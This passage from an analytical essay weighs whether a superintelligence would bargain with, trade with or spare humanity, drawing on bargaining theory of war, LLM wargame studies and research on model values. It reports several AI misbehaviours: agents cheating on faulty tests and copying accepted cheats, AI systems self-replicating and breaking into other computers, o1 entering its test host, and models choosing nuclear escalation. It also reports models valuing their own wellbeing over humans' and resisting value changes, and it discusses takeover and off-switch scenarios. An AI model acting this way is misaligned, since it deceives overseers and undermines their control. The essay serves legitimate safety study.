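The tendency to cheat also faded quickly, which gives selection little to act on. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

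If companies kept the instructions and memories of agents whose work passed the tests and discarded the rest, as in the simulated market, agents that cheated would be copied more than honest ones whenever a test was faulty. Companies might also train new models on accepted work. Vaid says it is still unknown whether training on work that passed by cheating would cause lasting misbehaviour.

The people running such a system could discourage cheating, but Vaid's results suggest they would have to act quickly. Before the automatic check had accepted a cheat, a warning from an honest agent worked well. After that, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

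### If AI systems escaped control

Heylighen warned against letting AI agents copy themselves, and nearly everyone in this debate agrees. Müller and colleagues think the danger is close, because AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have broken into other computers to do so. They say this could lead to evolution but isn't evolution yet. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, AI systems could also evolve faster than living things, because they could pass on what they had learned and improve their own designs instead of depending on chance mutations.

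Boudry also expects some AI systems to escape eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He accepts that they would be hard to eliminate, because attempts to delete them would leave behind those best at hiding, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software rather than a catastrophe, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

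Parasites are a reassuring example partly because they need their hosts. An AI system that ran its own power stations wouldn't need people. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but he says those animals faced a uniquely intelligent species. Escaped AI systems, he argues, would have to compete with obedient ones working for people. His optimism therefore depends on the obedient systems being strong enough and staying obedient.

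A superintelligence might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich ask why a machine far more intelligent than people would submit to such a clumsy process when it could design its own successors. If it did, its goals at that point would matter more than any later selection. This argument works best for a single superintelligence without rivals. If there were several, those whose successors gained the most computers and energy would become the most common, however carefully each had planned. They might all see that competing was wasteful and still be unable to stop unless they could trust each other to keep an agreement.

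## When a purely rational agent would fight instead of bargaining

War destroys things that both sides could have used, so two rational enemies should be able to find a peaceful division that leaves each better off than fighting. Yet wars keep happening, which Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls the central puzzle about war. He sorts the usual explanations into three kinds: leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, or they may be rational and fight anyway.

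A machine without emotions might avoid some irrational wars. The puzzle is the best formal argument that a clear-headed mind would avoid conflict, because it doesn't assume the machine has harmless goals. Two sides that each want all of something can still both prefer to share it rather than fight over it.

### Why there should be a deal

Suppose two people are dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30, such as $31 and $69, is better for both than a fight.

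The same reasoning applies to the calm agent that turned down 60 units because it expected 85 from seizing the resource. The other side had only a 10% chance of keeping its 100 units, so it could expect no more than 10 from a fight and would have done better to offer 86 and keep 14. Explaining a fight therefore requires showing both that one side preferred fighting to a particular offer and that something stopped the other side from making a better one.

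Goldstein applies a general version of this model to AI. Let p be the machine's chance of winning a war against humans, and let d be the share of the prize that the war would destroy. The winner takes what is left, so war is worth p(1 − d) to the machine and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. The machine will accept a share x if it is at least as good as fighting, and humans will accept what remains on the same condition:

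p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

These limits are the ends of the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. The upper limit minus the lower limit is d, so the range is as wide as the share of the prize that war would destroy. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the prize, both sides prefer any division that gives the machine between 40% and 60%.

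The model assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, because they can pay each other, link one dispute to another or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A throne is harder to divide. Before the Franco-Prussian War, presumably nobody suggested that the two candidates for the Spanish crown take turns, but Fearon attributes that to custom and domestic politics, which might not matter to a machine.

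### A deal with a much stronger machine

A deal that both sides prefer to war can still be a terrible deal for one of them.

| Machine's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Humans' share in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | about 1% to 2% |

As the machine's chance of winning approaches certainty, the least that humans might get approaches zero and the most approaches d, the amount the fight would destroy. A superintelligence sure of victory would give up no more than that.

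It would probably give up less. Fearon also describes a negotiation in which one side makes a demand and the other can only accept it or fight. If the first side knows exactly what the second can expect from a war, it demands so much that the second only just prefers to give in. In the last row of the table, that would leave humans with about 1%. This counts as peace in the model, although humans might have handed over nearly everything they had.

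The share that war destroys would presumably fall too as the machine became stronger, so Goldstein limits his argument to AI that is roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks bargaining models don't apply to far stronger systems, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. In the equations, some deal remains possible until d reaches zero. But negotiating a deal and checking that people kept it would also take effort, and if that used up more than a fight would, the machine would do better to fight.

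The sunlight argument is an extreme case. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6.4 million metres, 150 billion metres away. Its share of the Sun's light is

(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He writes that asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight would be like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to a stranger unless he wants to.

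People also pay to avoid trouble, which the comparison to a gift leaves out. Arnault might well pay $77 to settle a frivolous lawsuit that his lawyers would need a day to win. In the bargaining model, a machine that was sure of winning would still prefer to leave Earth its light if a war would destroy more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If the machine expected to use the Sun for a billion years, a war that delayed it by six months would waste more than Earth's entire share.

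Humans would have to be able to cause such a delay, though, and the machine could offer them much less than all of Earth's sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's figures 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine that cared even slightly about people might leave them more without being threatened, but it would do so because it cared, and the size of the Sun would only reduce the share of energy it had to give up.

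### Machines that want less, or dislike risk

These calculations assume that the machine values resources linearly, so that the last unit of energy is worth as much to it as the first. If the value instead grows with the square root of the amount, four times as much energy is worth only twice as much to the machine, and it would prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. If it had an even chance of winning and fighting would destroy 20% of the prize, it would accept a guaranteed 20% rather than fight, whereas the linear machine would need at least 40%.

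This makes peace easier when the outcome of a war is in doubt. It hardly helps humans against a machine that is certain to win, because such a machine takes no risk by fighting and would still give up at most d to avoid a war.

A machine that was easily satisfied would be much safer. If it had no use for more than half of the prize, it would accept half even if it were sure it could take everything, and humans could keep the rest. It would still fight if humans threatened its half.

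Yudkowsky doubts that people would stop at building such a machine. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks training AI to solve hard problems makes it tenacious. His example is o1, an OpenAI model that had to break into a program in a security test. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting, so o1 found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer.

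The behaviour of o1 is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of a drive to gain resources without limit, since the task was over once it had the answer. The commercial argument is harder to answer, because a hundred machines with limited goals would not protect anyone from one whose goal required the whole Sun.

Some goals would make a deal harder to reach than the linear calculation suggests. If a project needed 95% of the Sun's energy and was useless with less, a machine pursuing it would refuse an even split and gamble on getting everything. Fearon compares leaders who like such risks to compulsive gamblers. He thinks they have been rare, though Hitler may have been one, but human history is little guide to what goals a machine might be given.

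### Disagreeing about who would win

Even if there is nearly always a deal that beats fighting, rational enemies might still fight because they disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the prize. The machine thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the prize. Humans think they have a 50% chance, so they won't accept less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The two demands add up to 112%, so no division can meet both.

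Fearon argues that perfectly rational sides with the same information would make the same estimate of how a war would go, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each can also get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect some "blustering" from St Petersburg.

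A side may also lose its advantage by proving it has one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought their forces would almost certainly beat Japan's. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but it couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

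A superintelligence could be in the same position. If it had found a flaw that would let it shut down a country's power grid, it might be able to prove this only by demonstrating the flaw, which engineers could then fix. Goldstein gives several other reasons why people might misjudge an AI's strength. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, people would have no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and a biological weapon might do nothing to a machine. He also expects many people to assume that AI will always be a docile tool, so they would see no need to bargain with it.

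Even if a superintelligence had no emotions, a war could start because one side turned down a deal it should have accepted. The superintelligence might be very good at judging what people would accept. But if it remained unsure, it could rationally risk war by demanding more, because it would gain more if people gave in.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Rational enemies can also fight when they agree about their chances of winning. Suppose humans and a machine have 100 units of energy to divide in each of two years. A war in the first year would decide who gets the energy in both years and would destroy 20% of it. Humans have a 70% chance of winning, so they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 200 = 112 units from fighting.

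By the second year, the machine will have improved so much that humans would have only a 5% chance of winning a war. It could then insist on leaving them with 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units. Even if it gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would get only 104 by keeping the peace, so they do better to attack now.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 60 units each year. Humans would get 120 in total, and the machine would get 80 instead of the 48 it can expect from war. But in the second year, nothing would stop the machine from demanding more. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and considers it the proper explanation of preventive war. The declining side fights because it would have to accept much worse terms if it waited, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

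In this example, humans start the war because the machine's abilities are growing, even if it is entirely free of anger and ambition. Goldstein compares such an attack to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He points out that the machine might also foresee the attack and strike first. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause such shifts in power because its abilities sometimes jump suddenly and it could help to improve itself. Bargaining has a better chance when power shifts gradually, so he suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve and how far they may improve other AI systems.

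An off switch raises the same difficulty, because any agreement about it changes who would win the next dispute. The side that concedes, whether the machine by accepting a switch or people by removing one, gives up much of its power to resist later demands.

The switch could also give a large advantage to whoever acted first. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. Suppose that either the machine or humans would have a 70% chance of winning by striking first, and that war would destroy 20% of the prize. Each side would then need at least 56% of the prize to choose peace over attacking first, and no division can give both sides that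 much.

Fearon doubts that an advantage this large has often been the whole cause of a war between states. He thinks a smaller advantage more often shrinks the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve. But people might be able to disable a machine by pressing a button, which a government usually can't do to a rival country.

A machine could perhaps make promises that a government can't. It might rewrite its goals so that it wanted to keep the agreement, or hand over some of its computers, much as rising states have sometimes had reason to give up part of their new strength to avoid being attacked. Checking that it had handed over the computers would be fairly easy, provided there were no hidden ones, but checking that it had changed its goals would be much harder.

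Goldstein adds a third difficulty, mainly that of keeping a war limited once it has begun. Enemies often respect limits they never negotiated, such as stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas, because each expects the other to notice the same limit. These limits, called focal points, work best when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI might have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for its sparing theirs, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities. He suggests people could create focal points on purpose, for example by giving AI systems their own territory in Antarctica.

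Failure to coordinate seems a weaker reason to expect disaster than shifting power. Fearon thinks two sides that want the same outcome, and only have to coordinate on it, should usually be able to do so by talking. A superintelligence could presumably explain very clearly which limits it was proposing. People would still have to believe it, but that is again the problem of trust.

### Trade and legal rights

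A machine gains more from peace if it profits from dealing with people. Those who expect it to trade with us often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky explains the principle in his MIRI essay with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes ten hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

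Freedonia is better off trading with Sylvania than ignoring it, but the example leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. Suppose a group of people sold a machine goods worth 10 units a year, and the machine could produce 100 units a year on their land. The machine would gain 90 units a year by getting rid of them, even if they still had a comparative advantage in making something. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't keep horses out of glue factories once cars arrived, and that European settlers found Native Americans' land more profitable than trade with its owners.

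In the bargaining model, trade helps by increasing d, because a war would destroy the goods and services that people would have supplied. This would protect people only while they were hard to replace.

Legal rights could help for a different reason. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts so that they can trade, citing *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which he wrote with Peter Salib. An AI that can own nothing gains nothing from keeping the peace, so even a small chance of winning a war could make one worthwhile. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the prize. Fighting would then get it 24% of the original prize on average, while peace would get it nothing. If it already owned 30%, it would expect to lose by fighting.

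This is a sensible argument about AI systems that are weaker than humanity or roughly equal to it. But a superintelligence with a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed 1% of the prize would want at least 98% of the prize before it preferred peace. It might also not need courts to protect its property, and have no reason to fear them when it took someone else's. And an AI that could own property could buy more computers, which might cause the shift in power that makes people want to attack early. Rights would therefore have to come with some limit on how fast AI systems could turn wealth into power.

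Goldstein would also consider letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on research suggesting that democracies almost never go to war with one another. That research is about human democracies, and nobody knows whether it would apply to a state whose voters were AI systems that could be copied.

### Language models in simulated crises

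Researchers have studied how AI behaves in a conflict by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model run all eight countries in a game. On each of 14 turns, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating trade agreements to launching nuclear weapons, and a separate model described the results. Each of the five models tested played ten games in each of three scenarios.

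They scored every action, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even in the scenario that began without an attack, and they tended to build up their armed forces. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and 0.21% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Its explanation for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it" after a statement that many countries had nuclear weapons.

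All of these models are long out of date. The large differences between them suggest that training matters a great deal, so it is hard to generalize about AI.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, both announced their intentions, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

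All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and twice a rule that simulated accidents turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

The games include clear cases of opponents misjudging each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but most of its more aggressive moves went further than it had announced. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

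These results are only weak evidence against the idea that a calculating mind would choose peace, because escalating may have been a reasonable way to play. The rules gave the models little reason to make a deal. Whichever side escalated further usually gained territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. If only winning counts, war wastes nothing that either side cares about, so there is no bargaining range. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, they said that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another that failing to attack first would mean certain destruction.

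Payne suggests that the models used nuclear weapons so readily partly because they lacked the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If he is right, removing emotion could make war more likely. He also considers another explanation, that humans' record of restraint is only about 80 years long and may owe something to luck. Lack of fear can't be the whole explanation, because when GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute about alliances, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Two copies of Claude, playing a different scenario, finished in seven turns.

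Later studies found that wording strongly affects models' decisions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that in a game about sovereignty over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion, while an emphasis on norms strongly reduced escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested were willing to decide when researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game.

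That makes it hard to know whether a model's choice in a game reveals anything about what it would do outside one. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that the source of the escalation is still unknown. The models may have learned it from books about war, or the designers may have built it into the rules. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model acting as referee can cause escalation through its rulings. He thinks such games should be used to look for failures in AI systems, and that nobody should base military plans on the games without a safety case that others can check.

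These games differ even more from a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity. Payne's models were playing roles, and the profile of one leader described him as "unpredictable" and "cunning", so Gemini's writing about using unpredictability as a tool is hardly surprising. The models had nothing of their own to win or lose. They also played against other language models of roughly equal ability, whereas a superintelligence in conflict with humanity would be pursuing its own goal against much weaker opponents.

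Experiments could come closer to testing the bargaining theory. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to examine theories of international conflict, including Fearon's, without claiming that the models behave as states do. A useful next step would be to let models propose ways to divide something valuable, and to vary their chances of winning a fight, the damage it would do and whether they could enforce a deal. If they still fought when a good deal was available and enforceable, that would be evidence against the hope that intelligence leads to peace.

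## Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Humans facing a superintelligence would have several advantages that gorillas and ants never had when facing humans. People build AI and train it largely on their own writing. They can talk to it, make agreements with it and keep records of what it does, and they hold nearly all the power at the start. In other ways humans would be worse off than animals, because a superintelligence may need nothing from living things and may change faster than any species can adapt.

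### Makers with a head start

The difference that could help humans most is that people can shape AI, whereas gorillas had no control over how humans evolved. Developers can choose what a system learns from, which behaviour to reward and whether to release the result. They can also try to make human welfare part of its final goal. If they succeed, that would protect people better than any bargain with the system.

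How much it helps in practice depends on how well training works, because developers shape a trained system's goals without writing them directly. In traditional software, a programmer writes each instruction deliberately and can usually explain it. Training is more like a search for whatever does well on the training tasks, and it produces a complicated system that nobody fully understands. For example, the language model in the maze collected useless keys even though nobody had written an instruction to do so.

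Humans also own the data centres, and they can test a system before they depend on it. Some animals were once stronger than our ancestors too, but they couldn't foresee what early humans would become or agree to stop them. People can foresee what AI might become and agree to stop it, although companies and governments would have to cooperate. Humans have this advantage only until they hand over their power or lose it.

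Unlike animals, people might build a rival to the machine, which could give it a reason to attack them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing people would be easier than watching them all. A commenter replies that several AI guards for every person would use far less energy than the person's own body needs. If so, the machine wouldn't have to kill anyone, but people would live under permanent guard, much like animals in a reserve.

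### Trading with ants

Katja Grace (2023) disputes the common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. She argues that it is wrong about why people don't trade with ants, since ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, cleaning the outsides of skyscrapers and checking walls for leaks. People can't get that work by force, and all they can take from an ant is some dirt and a few crumbs.

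She estimates the price of hiring ants to clean. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants would eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day, a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clear of crumbs, whereas light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour. The trade doesn't happen because nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise to pay them, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Both sides would benefit a lot if people could tell ants even something as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you."

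AI systems can already talk to people, so humans don't face the communication obstacle that ants do and would be much easier to deal with. But Grace adds that humans may be less useful to AI than ants are to people. Ants can do many things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people do.

Soares makes a similar point about cows, which people keep partly because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful. The number of cows might collapse if lab-grown meat became good enough. He expects a sufficiently capable machine to stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. People could still offer to get out of the way, which would save the machine the trouble of removing them, but that offer is worth making only if they have somewhere left to go.

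People could also make more formal agreements with AI systems. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. Written records would let people check whether a system had kept its earlier promises. A good record would be less reassuring if the system had been too weak to break its promises.

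### Air, water and time

People have practical reasons to protect nature, apart from any affection for it. They breathe the same air as gorillas and need insects to pollinate their crops, and a city that cleans up its river for its own sake also helps the otters. A machine that ran its own power stations might not need breathable air, edible plants or a mild climate, so it might have no practical reason to preserve the conditions humans need to live.

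The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, thinks very fast industrial growth could kill people by ruining the climate. He finds this more plausible than a machine enclosing the Sun. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would slow the machine down by about a month, so it could easily avoid the harm, but only if it had some reason to accept the delay.

Humans may also have less time to adapt to AI than other animals had to adapt to humans. It took people many thousands of years to become as dangerous to other species as they are now, and most animals still couldn't adapt. Humans adapt faster than other animals because they can pass a law or invent a vaccine without waiting for a new generation. But laws often take years, and AI systems may gain new abilities in months. Fast progress would also shorten the time a machine depended on people's work.

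### Whether a little concern would be enough

Christiano and Soares disagree mainly about whether a superintelligence would be completely indifferent to people. Soares argues that an indifferent machine would take the energy stored in living things as well as the Sun's, as long as collecting it yielded more energy than it used. Christiano replies that the gain would be minute, and guesses that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to the machine's resources. That estimate fits the tiny share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

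The world economy produces very roughly $100 trillion a year, so a comparable sacrifice for humanity would be between $100 and $100,000 a year. Christiano points out that people would collectively be willing to spend more than $100 a year on all sorts of things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive would be enough for a machine to spare them, just as a slight preference is enough for someone to step round a beetle.

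Christiano thinks such a preference is quite likely. Humans are the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed, and they do care a little about creatures too weak to repay them. Humans evolved this concern without anyone intending it, whereas AI developers are at least trying to make their systems kind, and they train them on the writing of people who are sometimes kind. Such slight concern would also rarely hurt a system's performance in training, so training would do little to remove it. Christiano accepts that a system would lose its kindness if it spent long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

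Soares answers that the concern would have to be of the right kind, and that getting a machine to care slightly in the right way is almost as hard as getting it to care a lot. For example, a machine might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, but only those who worded their wishes very carefully might survive. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and never let the baby grow up. Soares applies this to humans and fish in the discussion under another of his essays, *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*. He says he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on turning them into creatures that could learn the meaning of friendship.

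Christiano thinks ordinary people are less eager to improve others. He expects that if most people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else. They would ask the creatures, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting a machine to change people to suit itself instead of killing them.

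Christiano has the better argument about survival. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and a superintelligence would almost certainly learn this, so a machine with any concern for people's preferences would probably not start by killing them. His argument is much less reassuring about what their lives would be like. Someone can care sincerely about an animal's suffering without wanting more of that animal to exist. One commenter, for example, would spend a large part of their own money to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

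Other commenters ask why the machine would inherit only the pleasant human tendencies. They argue that if it could have a trillionth of human kindness, it could also have a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others. Christiano agrees that a machine might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, but he disputes the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

He also doesn't expect slight concern for humans to make a takeover safe. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Sparing humans would use few resources, but machines fighting one another might not be able to risk a delay of a few days. Weaker systems might also kill people to win, and a machine might have a use for Earth in particular, perhaps as a giant data centre.

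*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that niceness isn't a single scale. A system that acts nicely 95% of the time doesn't necessarily have 95% of a nice person's values, because it may act that way for many different reasons. A parable by Soares, reprinted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, illustrates how a superintelligence could keep something from human culture but nothing that people wanted it to keep. In the parable, it destroys humanity and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human shapes perform dances that satisfy some drive left over from its training.

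### Care that misses what the ants want

A machine that sincerely tried to serve people might still do it badly if it understood far more than they did. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this through the imaginary memoirs of humans whose purpose is to serve ants. He assumes the humans obey and asks whether any version of obedience would turn out well for the ants.

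In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, because ants can understand those things. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In the second, the humans can act more freely, but they want the satisfaction of killing an anteater close to a colony. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants, and some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans spear them.

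Conitzer then considers restricting what the humans may do. Some may study the world but can only tell the ants what they learn. They can explain where the food is, but not infection. Others may act, but only in ways an ant would recognise, so they can steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. In both cases, rules that would stop anyone from farming anteaters also stop the humans from saving the ants.

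In the last two memoirs, the humans have much more power. One group treats the Ant Hill as sacred and colonises the galaxy to protect it, but leaves the ants on Earth as they are. In the other, a Council decides what ants would want if they understood physics. It concludes that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so engineers build the spaceships. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what an ant would want if it understood physics, because an ant that could do so would be a very different creature.

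The humans in these stories aren't indifferent, so the memoirs show a different kind of failure from Dewey's and Hawking's ant examples. But the result depends on how much humans resemble ants. Conitzer allows that, with enough study and help, people might be able to follow a superintelligence's plans and so still take a useful part in decisions. He isn't confident of this, and suggests that the century-long struggle to make intuitive sense of quantum physics may show the limits of human understanding. People do have one clear advantage over ants, since they could object to an anteater farm as soon as they recognised it as one, but he worries that they might never recognise it.

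### What models learn from human writing

Training on human writing gives AI a detailed account of what humans, the weaker party, want and fear, which humans never got from gorillas. The same writing also shows how people treat those weaker than themselves. Several studies have examined what language models learn from it.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. Their answers followed Western custom, classing 49% of the statements about fur as wrong but only 28% of those about meat. Four models also had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. In most cases involving pigs, cows and chickens, they accepted the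 harm or discussed it neutrally, but for cats, dogs and dolphins they refused 95% of the time.

The models seem to have learned the human pattern of concern, including its exceptions for animals people want to eat. Human writing ranks people highest, so a machine that copied this ranking would protect them. But the pattern also includes excusing harm to whoever is useful, so copying it could put people at risk too.

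Training can change what a model says about animals, sometimes by accident. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to rate how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10. The models gave animals an average of 4.04, compared with 6.25 from 500 people. Safety training appears to lower the rating for animals, perhaps because discouraging models from claiming to be conscious also makes them less likely to attribute minds to others. It had no clear effect on the ratings for humans.

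A model's written answers about animals may not match its actions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) notes that earlier tests scored only written answers, not what models did when they had tools to act with. It tests leading models in the role of a travel agent and reports that they would book a customer a bullfight.

A model that made such a booking would presumably have nothing against bulls. It would be choosing what seemed to fit the customer's request, and would give the animals' interests too little weight to change the booking. That is close to the indifference people fear from a superintelligence. Christiano's argument also needs a test of whether a model will give something up to avoid killing an animal. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures this in AI agents.

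### Exchange rates between lives

A more alarming set of results comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving an AI model from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. From thousands of such choices, they worked out a score, or utility, for each outcome. They then fitted a curve to show how the utility grows with the number N of lives saved, or of years of good life gained:

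U(N) = a ln N + b

Here a and b are numbers estimated separately for each group. If two groups have the same a, the model is indifferent between N₁ of the first and N₂ of the second when

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

For example, if a is 1 and b is 2.3 higher for the second group, one life from that group counts as much as about ten from the first. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of some humans.

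If a superintelligence made decisions at such rates, it might sacrifice people for the sake of other machines. More reassuringly, the same study found that more capable models generally had a stronger dislike of outcomes that gave AI power by force, though there were exceptions. But they were also less willing to accept changes to their values.

Critics doubt that these rankings reflect the models' values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answers with and without a neutral option, and found a ranking of countries when the model had no neutral option. It concludes that the method largely creates the preferences it appears to find. Rewording the questions made GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities much weaker. Mazeika's group reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues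 that a model's preferences also change with the setting in which people use it.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of different animals. Their choices were so consistent that rankings fitted to them predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

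Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of improving, since telling them how important it was to do well produced the better piece of work 76.8% of the time. A model's ranking of species therefore isn't evidence that it will work harder for the animals at the top.

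The worry remains despite this result, because choosing an outcome is different from working hard for it. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would rescue from a burning museum, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. A machine deciding whether to clear a city for a power station would be making a choice, which even a weak preference can settle.

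### If intelligence decided who counts

As Bolotnikova argued, a superintelligence could use people's usual excuse for how they treat animals, that animals are less intelligent, to justify treating people the same way. It might do so if its training had taught it that intelligence determines moral status, meaning how much someone matters for their own sake.

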